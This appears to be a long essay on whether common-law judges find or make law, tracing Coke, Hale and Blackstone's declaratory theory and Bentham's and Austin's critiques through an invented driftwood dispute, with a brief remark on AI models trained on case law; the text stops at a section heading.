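# Do Judges Find the Law or Make It? The Declaratory Theory, Judicial Lawmaking and AI That Learns from Precedent

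## Common law, precedent and the question of who makes the rules

Common law is found in court decisions and legal tradition, not in statutes. It grew up in the courts of the English kings after the Norman Conquest of 1066 and spread with the British Empire. About a third of the world's population now lives under common law or a mix of common and codified law. Legislatures can generally replace a common-law rule with a statute, and often do, but they have left the basic rules in large areas of private law to the courts. Hodge (2019) includes contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) among these areas in *The scope of judicial law-making in the common law tradition*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court.

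Lawyers have disagreed for more than two centuries about whether judges find such rules or make them. An invented case makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### A dispute over driftwood

After a storm, a woman named Marsh drags planks of driftwood up a public beach, stacks them above the tide line and puts a stone on top, which is how beachcombers on that coast mark a pile as taken. While she is away fetching a trailer, a man named Dunn loads the planks into his van, and he later builds a shed with them. Marsh sues him for their value in a country where no statute deals with driftwood.

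The trial judge first has to decide what happened. Dunn says that he saw no stone and thought the tide had left the wood there. If the parties disputed only the facts, the judge would decide whom to believe, and no later court would have reason to cite the case. In most cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties agree on the law and disagree about events. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or must take into account, and it comes from a case in which the parties dispute the law itself.

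Marsh and Dunn do dispute it. The judge believes Marsh about the stone, but Dunn argues that unattended wood on a beach belongs to whoever carries it off. Both lawyers look for earlier decisions about things that nobody owns, and Dunn's lawyer finds a real one from New York. A man named Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when another man, Pierson, killed it and took it away. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post argued that hot pursuit was enough to make the fox his, but the majority, citing ancient authorities, disagreed. A foreign decision does not bind the judge, though she may find it persuasive. She reasons that Marsh, like Post, had not yet secured what she was after, and rules for Dunn.

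Marsh appeals. Higher courts mostly leave the facts to the trial judge and decide the point of law. In the lecture *What do Supreme Court judges do all day?*, Reed (2026), the President of the UK Supreme Court, described an appeal about whether the Scottish Ministers could be liable for an alleged assault by a judge. His court held that they could not be liable, although no court had yet established whether the assault took place.

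In *Marsh v Dunn* the appeal court reverses the trial judge. In its written judgment, the court sets out the facts, identifies the legal question, gives reasons, states a ruling and announces who wins. The ruling is that a person who gathers ownerless driftwood above the tide line and marks the pile becomes its owner. Lawyers call this the holding, or *ratio decidendi*. It is the proposition of law for which the case is authority, and it binds later courts. The judges also remark in passing that placing a stone on wood still lying in the surf would not make anyone its owner. That remark is *obiter dictum*, which later courts are free to ignore.

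The scope of the holding is less certain. Judges seldom label their holdings, and even when they do, the exact words do not bind later courts as the words of a statute would. *Marsh* might cover only driftwood, or seaweed and sea coal as well, or anything that has no owner. The best-known British example of this difficulty is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The law report gave the holding as a duty that manufacturers of "food, medicine or the like" owe consumers. But as Hodge noted, a much wider principle in one of the judgments, about the care people owe their neighbours, became the standard test for negligently caused injury and damage.

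### Distinguishing, overruling and the past

Five years later a second gatherer marks a pile, leaves it for six weeks and returns to find it gone. Her case falls within the holding of *Marsh* because she gathered ownerless wood above the tide line and marked it. The trial judge may still decline to apply the precedent, by ruling that a gatherer who stays away for an unreasonable time loses her claim. Declining to follow a precedent because the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters is called distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep all the factors in the old holding and add to them, and it must still support the result in the old case. The six-week ruling meets both limits. It keeps the old factors and adds one about time away, and it still supports the result in *Marsh* because Marsh was coming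 straight back with a trailer.

Even the lowest court can distinguish a decision of the highest court. Lawyers do not usually describe this as changing the law. They treat *Marsh* as having always been open to such exceptions, though nobody had mentioned them, and a competent lawyer would not read its holding as the whole of the law.

A court overrules an earlier decision when it rejects that decision's rule, and only some courts have the power to do this. In the UK Supreme Court case *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), for example, a child whose life expectancy had fallen because of clinical negligence claimed the money she would have earned in the years she had lost. The High Court rejected the claim because it had to follow *Croke v Wiseman*, a Court of Appeal decision from the early 1980s. It let her go directly to the Supreme Court, which ruled for her by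 four to one, as the law firm Kennedys' *Supreme Court judgment* (2026) reports. *Croke* had restricted such claims by young children for four decades, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court Removes Bar On Lost Years Damages For Young Children* (2026).

The UK's highest court can also depart from its own decisions. It gave itself that freedom in 1966, when it was still a committee of the House of Lords. Mills & Reeve's *What happens when Supreme Court changes its mind* quotes the accompanying warning about the danger of disturbing existing contracts and settlements.

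The danger exists because overruling normally has retroactive effect, meaning that the court applies the newly announced rule to earlier events. Suppose that thirty years on, the highest court in the driftwood country overrules *Marsh* and holds that nobody owns driftwood until they have taken it off the beach. A gatherer who marked a pile the previous winter and whose case is now before the courts loses the wood, although any lawyer she had asked at the time would have told her it was hers. Lord Nicholls acknowledged the problem in the House of Lords' *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005), writing that people arrange their affairs by what they understand the law to be, and that a retrospective change can be disruptive and seem unfair. His example was the ginger beer maker, whose duties depended on a decision that came after he had sold the bottle.

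### Two accounts of the same decision

According to the declaratory theory, judges find and state law that already exists, and their decisions are evidence of it. A court that overrules *Marsh* therefore corrects a mistaken statement of the law without changing the law itself.

According to the opposing view, judicial lawmaking, judges create or change legal rules by deciding cases. On this view, a court that overrules *Marsh* replaces the old rule with a new one and applies the new rule to people who acted under the old one.

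The Open University's *Do judges make law?* introduces the dispute through William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who gave the declaratory theory its classic form, and Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who attacked it.

Ordinary court practice does not settle the matter, because different parts of it favour different sides. Retroactive effect makes good sense if the earlier decision was simply mistaken about the law. Lord Reid, a leading British judge of the 1960s and 1970s, reasoned in just this way in a passage that Lord Nicholls quoted: if an existing rule is wrong, "we must decide that it always has been wrong". The habit of treating distinctions as present all along points in the same direction. (Lord Reid is a reminder that practice and theory can part company. Hodge records that he also dismissed the declaratory theory as "a fairy tale".)

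The declaratory theory has more trouble with the binding force of precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it give good reason to think it got the law right. It has practical authority if the law is what the court stated *because* the court stated it. Evidence needs only theoretical authority, and a judge can normally set aside evidence that she is convinced is misleading. But a common-law judge must often follow or distinguish a higher court's decision even if she is sure it was wrong when it was decided. Defenders of the declaratory theory have to explain why mere evidence should bind judges so tightly, and some have tried to do so.

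### Three things a judge might find

The word "find" covers at least three different activities, and the appeal judges in *Marsh* could have been engaged in any of them.

They might have found a custom, meaning a practice that a community follows and treats as binding although nobody enacted it. Beachcombers on that coast respect a pile with a stone on it and think badly of anyone who does not, and the evidence for this would come from them. Justice Livingston wanted to proceed in roughly this way in the fox case, New York's *Pierson v. Post*. In his dissent, he thought the question belonged to "the arbitration of sportsmen" and not to the old treatises that counsel had cited. But even a well-proven custom may lack legal force, so a court that reported the beachcombers' practice accurately would still need a reason to enforce it. Duxbury's *Custom as Law in English Law* distinguishes three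 kinds of custom: those that courts recognise as already law, those that some authority has turned into law, and those without the force of law.

The judges might instead have found a rule that lawyers accept. Generations of practitioners and textbook writers may agree that a person comes to possess a thing by taking control of it and showing that she means to keep it, and the judges may have applied that understanding to planks. In *Finding Law*, Sachs (2019) describes the contrast with two old terms, custom *in pays* (in the country) and custom *in foro* (in the court). His example of custom *in foro* is the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far into the future an owner can leave it uncertain who will take the property. He writes that it would be silly to treat that rule as a popular custom like eating with a knife and fork. Lawyers still know it, teach it and hold one another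 to it.

The remaining possibility is a moral principle, for instance that nobody should take the benefit of another person's labour without paying. A judge who finds a rule in this sense claims that the rule is right, even if no beachcomber or lawyer has ever accepted it.

Much of the quarrel over judges comes from confusing popular custom with lawyers' custom. A critic points out that ordinary people have never heard of the rule against perpetuities and concludes that judges must have invented it. This refutes the claim that the rule was a popular custom, but not the claim that it was a custom among lawyers. The opposite mistake is to show that lawyers shared a rule before the court announced it, and then to credit the rule with the authority of the whole community. A judge can honestly and accurately find a rule among lawyers that most people would reject if asked. Sachs argues that such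 rules still belong to society at large, much as people who cannot tell an elm from a beech rely on botanists to know the difference. He also grants that the process need not be democratic or fair, and that the rules might be terrible.

Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as enactment or official practice, and not on moral merit. A positivist will therefore deny that a principle is law merely because it is right. But a positivist can also deny that judges make the common law, because a custom is a social fact too, although many lawyers assume otherwise. In 1973 the legal historian A.W.B. Simpson described the common law as practices and ideas received by "a caste of lawyers" and offered this as an objection to positivism. Leiter (2007), in *Simpson’s “The Common Law and Legal Theory”*, replied that a modern positivist would say nearly the same thing.

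He had in mind H.L.A. Hart, the twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, who held that law rests on a custom among officials about what counts as law, which the wider public need not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that Hart saw the risk that law could therefore drift away from the life of the society it governs.

### What judges do, can do and should do

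Three separate questions also tend to travel under the one heading of whether judges make law.

What judges do is a descriptive question, so evidence about courts bears on it. Senior British judges now talk freely of making law. Hodge called the idea that judges discover it a "myth", and in her lecture *The ever-developing common law*, Carr (2026), the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, described negligence as "almost entirely judge-made". Reed gave a more guarded account in the same week. He said that applying legal rules is not mechanical and that his court takes cases because the law in them is unclear, but that the justices resolve them by legal reasoning and not by personal belief. He then described a decision to allow injunctions against people who could not yet be identified and had not yet done anything wrong. The court derived this "completely new form of order" from long-standing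 principles about when a remedy is due. The facts of that decision are consistent with calling it either making law or finding it.

Judges' statements about their work are evidence, but they can mislead. Officially, French courts only apply the law. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that French law on civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the Civil Code and a vast body of cases interpreting them, and that advocates regularly cite these cases even though judgments do not mention them.

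Whether judges *could* find unwritten law, if their legal system required it, is a conceptual question. Lindley (2025), in *Interpretive Lawmaking*, writes that for nearly a century American legal thought has mostly said they cannot, holding instead that judges necessarily make a rule where no text supplies one. Sachs argues that they can, because people find rules of grammar and etiquette every day although nobody enacted them. He claims only that finding law is possible and leaves open whether any actual court does it. His argument would therefore stand even if surveyed judges said they make law and were right.

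The Open University gives the two standard worries about judicial lawmaking: it is unfair to hold people to a rule that did not exist when they acted, and judges do not answer to voters. Both worries concern what judges should do, and give no reason to believe that judges don't in fact make law. Still, the declaratory theory has sometimes appealed to people because they wished it were true.

Normative conclusions often depend on answers to the other questions. *Article III Lawmaking* sets out a hard-line argument that because American federal courts may never make law, and common-law judging is lawmaking, they are not allowed to do it. The argument is valid, but anyone who thinks common-law judges can find the law will reject the premise that common-law judging is lawmaking, and without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow.

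An AI model trained on case law learns from whatever the decisions record. If *Marsh v Dunn* records what beachcombers accept, the model learns something about a community's sense of fair dealing. If it records how lawyers think about possession, the model learns the habits of a profession, and if it records what a few appeal judges thought was good policy for beaches, the model learns their preference. The ruling would read the same in each case. The long-standing debate over whether judges find or make law therefore matters to legal alignment, which is research on designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods.

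## The classical view that judges declare existing custom

The best-known statements of the declaratory theory come from Edward Coke and Matthew Hale, both chief justices in seventeenth-century England, and from William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* began to appear in 1765. All three treated the common law as custom that judges swear to apply. They disagreed on some points, and Lobban (2022), in *Postema and the Common Law Tradition*, doubts that everyone from Coke to Edmund Burke, the late eighteenth-century politician, held a single theory.

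### Coke's artificial reason

According to *Prohibitions Del Roy*, Coke's report of a meeting in 1607, the Archbishop of Canterbury told King James I that the judges were only the king's delegates, so he could take cases from them and decide them himself. Coke replied that no king since the Norman Conquest had done so, and that the courts gave judgment according to the law and custom of England. James objected that the law was founded on reason, and that he had reason as well as the judges. Coke answered that God had given the king excellent gifts, but that the king had not studied English law. Disputes over people's lives, inheritances and goods, he said, called for "the artificial reason and judgment of law", which takes long study and experience to acquire. James was greatly offended and said this would put him under the law, which it was treason to affirm. Coke quoted the medieval jurist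 Bracton, who wrote that the king is under no man, but is under God and the law.

This story is Coke's own account and presents him favorably, as the editor Joyce Lee Malcolm indicates in her introduction to *Prohibitions del Roy* (1658), a later printing.

"Artificial" here means acquired by training, like a craft. In *The First Part of the Institutes of the Laws of England* (1628), Coke described the common law as "nothing else but reason, gotten by long study, observation, and experience", and added a Latin tag meaning that nobody is born a craftsman. The student learns the reasons behind the rules. A lawyer who knows a rule without its reason soon forgets it, but one who understands the reason can decide many other cases, because where the reasons are alike, the law is too. Lawyers reach this understanding by debating with one another. On this account, a judge's discretion means following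 the line of the law and not "the crooked cord of private opinion".

A fair-minded stranger who heard about Marsh's driftwood might ask which of the two deserved it more. A lawyer trained in Coke's way would ask what earlier courts had counted as taking possession of a fox, why they had done so, and whether the same reason holds for planks. Coke thought the lawyer's method gave better answers, because generations of learned men had refined the law beyond anything one clever person could devise. That is a good argument for letting judges decide cases instead of kings. But it also means that only trained people can know the law, which makes it hard to call the law the people's custom.

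### Hale on what a decision does

Hale distinguished a judgment's effect on the parties from its effect on everyone else. *The Declaratory Theory of Judicial Law-Making* (Beswick, 2025) quotes his view that a decision binds "as a Law between the Parties thereto", but that decisions "do not make a Law properly so called", because only the king and Parliament can make law. Dunn must therefore pay Marsh even if the appeal judges misread the law, unless a higher court reverses them. The judgment is evidence of what the law is for the next gatherer on the beach.

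Hale considered judicial decisions better evidence of the law than any private person's opinion, because the king chose judges for their learning, they gave judgment on oath, and they had the best materials to consult. Hale gave decisions particular weight when they agreed with one another over a long period.

He also saw that judges have more guidance in some cases than in others. Where custom gives an express answer, as it does on who inherits land, the judge only pronounces it. In a harder case, the judge has to deduce the answer from settled law. And when a will contains an obscure clause that no court has considered, the judge may have little guidance beyond the good sense of the matter. The idea that judges report existing law is very plausible for the rules of inheritance but much less so for the obscure clause.

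Treating decisions as evidence suited the practice of Hale's time. Steilen (2011), in *The Democratic Common Law*, writes that strict binding precedent developed only in the nineteenth century. Before then, judges consulted earlier decisions, but a decision's persuasiveness depended largely on its reasoning. The puzzle of why mere evidence should bind a judge who is sure it is wrong therefore arose mostly later.

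### Blackstone's argument

Blackstone set out the theory in a section of the *Commentaries* called *Of the Laws of England*. He divided the law into written law, meaning statutes, and unwritten law. Lawyers had written down much of the unwritten law in court records, reports and treatises, but he called it unwritten because its authority comes from "long and immemorial usage" and from its acceptance throughout the kingdom, whereas a statute gets its authority from a text that Parliament passed. The main part of the unwritten law is general custom, which is the common law in the strict sense. His examples include the rules that the eldest son alone inherits, that a deed needs a seal and that a lender can sue on a bond. He also counted legal maxims such as "the king can do no wrong" as customs, since the only way to prove a maxim is to show that it has always been the custom to observe it.

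Blackstone gave the task of saying what these customs are to the judges, whom he called the "depositary of the laws" and "living oracles". They know the law from study, experience and long familiarity with their predecessors' decisions, and they swear an oath to decide by the law of the land. A judge must therefore put aside his private judgment. His job is to "maintain and expound" the old law, not to pronounce a new one.

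Blackstone called earlier decisions "the principal and most authoritative evidence" that a custom exists, and he gave two reasons why later judges should follow them. Following precedent keeps the law from changing with each new judge's opinions. A decision also turns a point that was "uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" into "a permanent rule". The second reason is a problem for his view that judges declare existing custom, because if a point was indifferent, custom had not settled it, and the court that settled it did more than report a custom. He also compared English decisions to the rulings of a Roman emperor, which guided later judges. But the emperor was a lawmaker, and under the passage of Roman law in Blackstone's footnote, judges had to treat the emperor's ruling as law in all similar cases.

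Blackstone made an exception to the duty to follow precedent for a decision that is "manifestly absurd or unjust". Later judges then declare "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was not law". He illustrated the rule and the exception with half-brothers. English law did not let a man inherit land from his half-brother, even if the land then went to the king or another lord. Blackstone argued that a modern judge who departed from this rule would break his oath, even if he thought it harsh, because long custom had fixed it and nothing in it offended natural justice. But if a court allowed an elder half-brother to seize land that the younger had bought, later judges would not hesitate to say that the decision was unjust and so had never been law. The exception is narrow, so judges must apply rules they dislike, including rules whose reasons nobody remembers, unless the rules are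 flatly absurd or unjust.

This is how the theory explains overruling without treating it as legislation. In Beswick's description, the later court corrects the evidence of the law. So if a gatherer loses her planks when the highest court overrules *Marsh*, the theory implies that they were never legally hers.

Custom can also change, usually too slowly for anyone to date. Blackstone thought that Romans, Picts, Saxons, Danes and Normans had each "insensibly" brought customs into English law. Hale compared the law to the ship of the Argonauts, which was still the same ship when it came home, although its crew had replaced its timbers along the way. John Austin, a nineteenth-century critic, mocked the idea of a law existing "from eternity", but several scholars whom Beswick cites call that a caricature of the declaratory theory, which they read as an account of how the common law changes.

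The exception itself has a more serious weakness. Blackstone inferred that if a decision is unjust, it is "not the established custom of the realm". But a community can have an unjust custom, and a court can report it accurately. He relied on the presumption that the common law conforms to reason. Yet he did not presume this of local customs, some of which he thought bad enough for courts to reject.

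### Seven tests for a local custom

In Kent, under a custom called gavelkind, all the sons inherited together. In some old boroughs, the youngest son inherited everything. Courts knew about these two customs, but a person who relied on a less famous one normally had to prove to a jury of twelve that it existed and that it covered the land or right in dispute. The court then decided whether the custom was a good one, for which Blackstone listed seven requirements.

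| Test | What the custom needs | Blackstone's illustration or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Nobody can show when it began | A custom cannot prevail against an Act of Parliament, because the Act proves that there was a time without the custom |
| Continuity | The right has never lapsed | A right of way survives ten years without walkers, but ends if the right itself stops for a day |
| Peaceable use | People have accepted it without constant dispute | Customs began in common consent, and endless dispute shows that there was none |
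| Reasonableness | No good legal reason counts against it | A parish may keep animals off the common until 3 October, but not until the lord of the manor puts his own in, because he may never do so |
| Certainty | Its terms give a definite answer | Land can pass to the next male relative, but not to the "most worthy" one |
| Compulsion | People have to follow it | All the inhabitants may owe money for a bridge, but a custom of paying only if one likes is no custom |
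| Consistency | It does not contradict another custom | One neighbour cannot have a customary right to windows over a garden while the other has a customary right to block them |

The beachcombers' stone would do well on the tests of certainty and reasonableness. It would fail on age if Dunn could show that the practice started after a shipwreck in 1850, since Lobban notes that the limit of legal memory is 1189. It would fail on compulsion if gatherers respected one another's piles only out of politeness.

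General custom faced no comparable test. Coke wrote that a litigant could plead a custom of a village, a city or a county, but not of the whole kingdom, "for that is the common law", and the judges declared the common law from their own learning. They therefore didn't need to hear evidence from anyone outside the profession, whereas a village had to prove its practice to a jury. Lawyers decided even whether a local custom was reasonable, and Blackstone followed Coke in measuring this by legal reason rather than by "every unlearned man's reason".

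### Why the theory appealed

The theory is attractive partly because it limits the influence of judges' private opinions. A judge who accepts it cannot defend a ruling by saying that it is good policy. He has to show that the rule was already law, using records and reports that other lawyers can check. Blackstone's judge who pities the half-brother but rules against him does what the theory requires. A judge may still present his own preference as an old custom, but he then has to misdescribe the evidence, and his critics can point that out.

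The theory also separates judging from legislating. Hale held that only the king in Parliament could make law. Coke's quarrel with James shows how this division protected judges as well as restricting them. If deciding a case were a matter of will, the king would have had a strong claim to decide it himself, since the judges sat in his name. Coke could refuse him because deciding a case required legal learning, which the king lacked.

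Equal treatment is another reason for the theory. If the same law governs both cases, Marsh and the next gatherer should get the same ruling from any judge. The theory also makes retroactive rulings less unfair, though a gatherer who relied on a mistaken precedent is just as surprised to lose her wood.

Blackstone argued that customary law rests on the people's consent. He quoted the Roman jurist Julianus, who asked what difference it makes whether people show their approval of a law by voting or by "a uniform course of acting accordingly". On this view, a people that lives by a rule for centuries has adopted it. Blackstone contrasted customary law with the later Roman maxim that whatever pleases the emperor has the force of law. He thought that English law's dependence on custom was "internal evidence of freedom", since the people had probably introduced those customs by their own consent.

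The arguments from restraint and equal treatment would work for any settled body of rules, wherever it came from. Even if judges had invented the rule about half-brothers in the thirteenth century, later judges would still treat people more equally by following it. The argument from consent works only if the custom was the people's own.

### Whose custom was it?

Blackstone traced the law of the royal courts to the people's customs. King Alfred, he wrote, compiled the varied customs of the provinces into a book for the whole kingdom. Edgar and Edward the Confessor later reissued it with improvements, and the common law grew out of that collection. In his account, each district gave up some of its own usages in return for uniform law. But he acknowledged that Alfred's book was lost. It had reportedly survived into the reign of Edward IV, some three centuries before the *Commentaries*. Blackstone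 could only guess at its probable contents, so his evidence that ordinary people's practices had become the common law was weak.

Blackstone says that judges learn the law through study, experience in court, and familiarity with earlier judges' decisions. None of this involves observing how farmers or shopkeepers behave. Some of his examples of general custom do concern ordinary life, such as inheritance by the eldest son, but others, such as the existence of four superior courts, are arrangements of the legal system itself.

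The philosopher Gerald Postema, in a 1986 book, read Hale as holding that judges speak for the community and draw on the understandings behind people's everyday dealings. Lobban reread the passage on which this interpretation relies, which is about interpreting deeds, and found nothing in it about how ordinary people would read a deed. Hale's judge follows rules of interpretation that the courts have worked out. One of the central rules barred oral evidence about what a formal document meant, so the judge could not have asked the neighbours how they understood it.

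Lobban reports that Hale, in a manuscript written around 1668 and first published in 2015, defined law as the command of a superior with power to give rules. On this account, custom becomes law because long use implies that a legitimate lawmaker once laid it down, and because the present lawmaker tacitly consents to it by enforcing it. Custom's legal force therefore depends on the consent of the legislature rather than that of the people.

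Many later writers concluded that the custom was that of the legal profession. In 1908 the American jurist Roscoe Pound called it "a custom of judicial decision, not a custom of popular action", in a passage that Steilen quotes. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia thought that common law and popular custom had already diverged by the time of the Year Books, the reports of English cases that begin in the late thirteenth century. Simpson's "caste of lawyers", which Leiter likened to Hart's officials, fits this reading.

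This reading fits the sources better than Blackstone's story of popular consent. It is compatible with the declaratory theory, since judges can find lawyers' custom too, but it removes the best reason for thinking that judicial decisions record the public's views. Blackstone mentioned an exception, the custom of merchants, where courts took a rule from the people who followed it. The law upheld this custom in commercial dealings on the principle that people should be believed about their own trade.

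Steilen offers another way to connect the common law with the public, one that does not depend on where its rules began. He draws on Postema's later work, which treats artificial reason as something lawyers exercise together. The classical writers doubted that one person's natural reason could settle a practical dispute, and suspected that people often used it to justify what they already wanted. Their remedy was argument in open court, where each side had to answer an opponent with conflicting interests and the judge had to look for a solution that others in the community would think reasonable.

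Steilen then compares this process with deliberative democracy, the theory that laws are legitimate if they result from a public exchange of reasons that the people bound by them could accept. The parties to a common-law case tell the court how they read the precedents and why a rule should or should not apply to them. The court has to respond, ideally with reasons that even the loser can recognise as good. In one respect the process is more participatory than legislation, because litigants put their own case to the person who decides it. Steilen concedes that the judge alone makes the final decision, that many common-law judges are unelected, and that today's common law does not rest on popular custom, but he argues that judge-made law can still be legitimate.

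The argument is persuasive about the parties, since Marsh and Dunn both get a hearing and the court owes each of them an answer. But the other beachcombers and the owners of the land behind the beach will live under the ruling without having argued for or against it. Steilen says a court's reasons should also be acceptable to people like them. In support he quotes the philosopher Martin Golding, who wrote that a judge will want reasons that independent observers find acceptable, "especially other judges and lawyers". A court that satisfies those observers may have reasoned very well, but most people on the beach may still think it got the answer wrong.

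## The argument of Bentham, Austin and Holmes that judges make law

Bentham heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford as a teenager and spent much of his life attacking the system Blackstone described. In his unfinished *A Comment on the Commentaries*, first published in 1928 according to the bookseller AbeBooks, he criticised Blackstone's account of custom, statutes and judicial interpretation at length. *Truth versus Ashhurst*, in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 5*, is much shorter, easier to read and ruder. Bentham wrote it in 1792, after the judge Sir William Ashhurst assured a Middlesex grand jury that every man had the means of knowing the laws that bound him.

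### Laws for a dog

Bentham replied that hardly anyone could know a twentieth part of those laws. He said statutes were too bulky and badly arranged, and the common law was unknowable by nature. The Open University quotes him as saying that judges made the common law "just as a man makes laws for his dog". The man waits until the dog does something he dislikes and then beats it. Likewise, people could learn the rules only by watching whom the courts hanged, jailed or fined.

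Dunn, who drove off with Marsh's driftwood, might feel like the dog in Bentham's analogy. He had to pay under a ruling that no court had announced when he loaded his van. If he had no way of knowing the rule, Bentham is right that the result is unfair. But a rule can exist without anyone being able to know it. A parliament could pass a statute and lock it in a drawer, and the people punished under it would have the same grievance. When Bentham complained about how bulky the statutes were, he assumed that unknown law is still law.

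The comparison is a stronger objection to the idea that judges report popular custom. A community cannot follow a practice and treat it as binding if none of its members could have known of it. So when a ruling surprises everyone, the judges cannot have found it in popular custom. They might still have found it among lawyers or derived it from a moral principle.

Bentham also complained that the common law has no fixed wording. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he called it a fictitious composition with "no known assemblage of words for its substance". On this view only the individual decisions are real, such as a ruling that one man must pay or that another may keep the land. Readers have to infer the rule behind the decisions, and they can infer different ones. One lawyer may read *Marsh* as a rule about driftwood and another as a rule about anything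 that nobody owns.

The lack of an official wording doesn't show that there is no law to find. The rules of grammar, Sachs's example, have no official text either, and linguists who word a rule differently may agree about every sentence they hear. The lack of an official wording matters when two versions of a legal rule fit all the past decisions but give different answers in the new case. The judge then can't determine from the precedents which version is right. If lawyers' understanding and the reasons behind the old cases don't help either, the judge has to choose, and his choice adds something to the law.

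Bentham thought talk of discovering law concealed this choice. Beswick quotes his charge that Blackstone had turned the common law into "an abstruse and invisible quiddity", meaning an essence that nobody can inspect. A legislator who proposes a rule has to say why it is a good one, but a judge who announces it as ancient law can avoid that question and the question of who gave him the power to make it.

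This is a serious complaint about how judges write, but it assumes that they make law, so it cannot prove that they do. It does give a reason to be wary of their testimony, because if judges gain from appearing only to report the law, their claim that they only declare it is weak evidence.

Bentham also argued that judges and lawyers profit from the law's obscurity. Draper (2004), in *'Corruptions In the Administration of Justice'*, cites *Scotch Reform*, Bentham's work on the Scottish civil courts, for his view that legal procedure should supply justice to everyone at the least expense. Bentham thought judges and lawyers, whose partnership he called "Judge and Co.", had the opposite interest. English judges at the time drew part of their income from fees, so long and complicated cases paid them better, and clients who could not find the law had to buy an opinion about it.

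He may have been right about the motive, but a profession can profit from guarding knowledge of something real. Doctors once profited from writing in Latin, which their patients could not read, though the diseases they treated were real.

### A code instead of cases

Bentham's remedy was a code in which a legislature would enact the whole of the law in words that ordinary people could understand. When the law needed to change, the legislature would change it openly. Each rule would have an official wording and a known author. People could read a rule before they acted, and they would need fewer lawyers to explain it.

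Bentham's view of what judges should do with the code is less clear. Lobban writes that the young Bentham favoured strict adherence to precedent because it would let people know what to expect, even though it left judges little room to adapt. Postema thinks that Bentham wanted both a code to guide the public and judges who were flexible in individual cases. Scholars still dispute whether these two aims are compatible. If judges may depart from the code whenever that would do more good, someone who relies on it may still lose. But if they must always follow it, the drafters have to foresee every kind of case, such as a burst reservoir or a marked pile of planks.

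French experience suggests that a code reduces judicial lawmaking without ending it, since the code's five short articles on civil wrongs needed a vast body of cases to make them usable. Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, made the general point in a sermon before the king in 1717, saying that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote them. Unlike case law, though, a code gives people an authoritative text that they can consult in advance and that the legislature can amend when judges read it badly.

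### Austin's sovereign

John Austin was Bentham's neighbour and friend. He lectured on the philosophy of law at the new University of London but gave up after three classes of no more than six or seven students each. He published one book on the subject in his lifetime, and his widow, Sarah Austin, edited his lectures after he died in 1859. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin* quotes a writer who in 1883 called his work "the staple of jurisprudence" in English legal education.

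Bentham had mostly complained about the common law, but Austin, in *The province of jurisprudence determined* (1832), offered a theory of why it must have a maker. He defined a command as an expressed wish that another person act or refrain from acting, made by someone with the power and the intention to inflict some harm if that person disobeys. A law is a command that covers a class of acts, so "Thieves shall be hanged" is a law, but a judge's order to hang a particular thief is not. The law of a state comes from its sovereign, the person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else.

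Austin argued that even a custom becomes law only when the courts adopt it. People followed customs before any ruler told them to, but he called such customs "positive morality" because only other people's disapproval backed them. On Marsh's beach, a man who took from a marked pile used to get only cold looks. Since the appeal court's ruling he has to pay damages, so by Austin's account the rule became law with that ruling.

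But the sovereign never commanded anyone to respect piles of driftwood. Austin argued that the command was tacit. Judges are the sovereign's subordinates, and when the legislature lets them enforce rules that they made and it could reverse, it shows that it wants people to obey those rules. Austin therefore rejected the view of the German admirers of custom that popular practice made law by itself. He also rejected the view, common among opponents of judge-made law, that judges alone created it.

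This theory explains where a rule gets its legal force, not where judges get its content. If the judges in *Marsh* had copied the beachcombers' rule exactly, Austin would say that they had made it law, and by his definition he would be right, even though they had found the rule already in use among the beachcombers.

The argument that judges make law also depends on defining law as a kind of command. *Rehabilitating the Declaratory Theory of the Common Law* (Zamulinski, 2014) describes an imaginary legal system in which judges could literally discover what they could justifiably call law. If that description is coherent, the idea that all law needs an author comes from Austin's definition and isn't true of law in general.

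Austin's argument was stronger when he separated whether a law exists from whether it is good. Blackstone had written that human laws contrary to the laws of God are invalid, which Austin called "stark nonsense". If a sovereign made some harmless act a capital offence, a man who committed it could tell the court that God forbids such laws, but the court would still hang him.

The same reasoning counts against Blackstone's claim that a flatly unjust precedent was never law, because people won and lost cases under such precedents, whatever later judges said. Blackstone could answer that courts sometimes enforce mistakes, but he would need a way to identify mistakes other than by the injustice of the result.

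### Judges as useful legislators

In lectures published after his death, which Beswick quotes, Austin dismissed the declaratory theory as a "childish fiction" in which the common law is "a miraculous something made by nobody". He disliked the pretence far more than the lawmaking, and wrote that he could not see how society "could possibly have gone on if judges had not legislated". He even thought that in every country judge-made law was far better made than statutes.

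Austin thought that Bentham should have blamed judges for legislating timidly, bit by bit, and behind vague phrases. His example was Lord Mansfield, the eighteenth-century chief justice. English law would not enforce a promise without "consideration", roughly something given in exchange for it. Mansfield ruled that a moral obligation was enough. Austin objected that, because people disagree about morality, this allowed a judge to enforce "just whatever he pleases". He added that legislatures can be just as evasive when they pass statutes that claim only to explain the old law but actually change it.

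Bentham and Austin agreed that judges make law, although Bentham considered it an abuse and Austin a public service. Austin's agreement makes it harder to attribute Bentham's view solely to his hatred of lawyers.

### Gray's telegraph company

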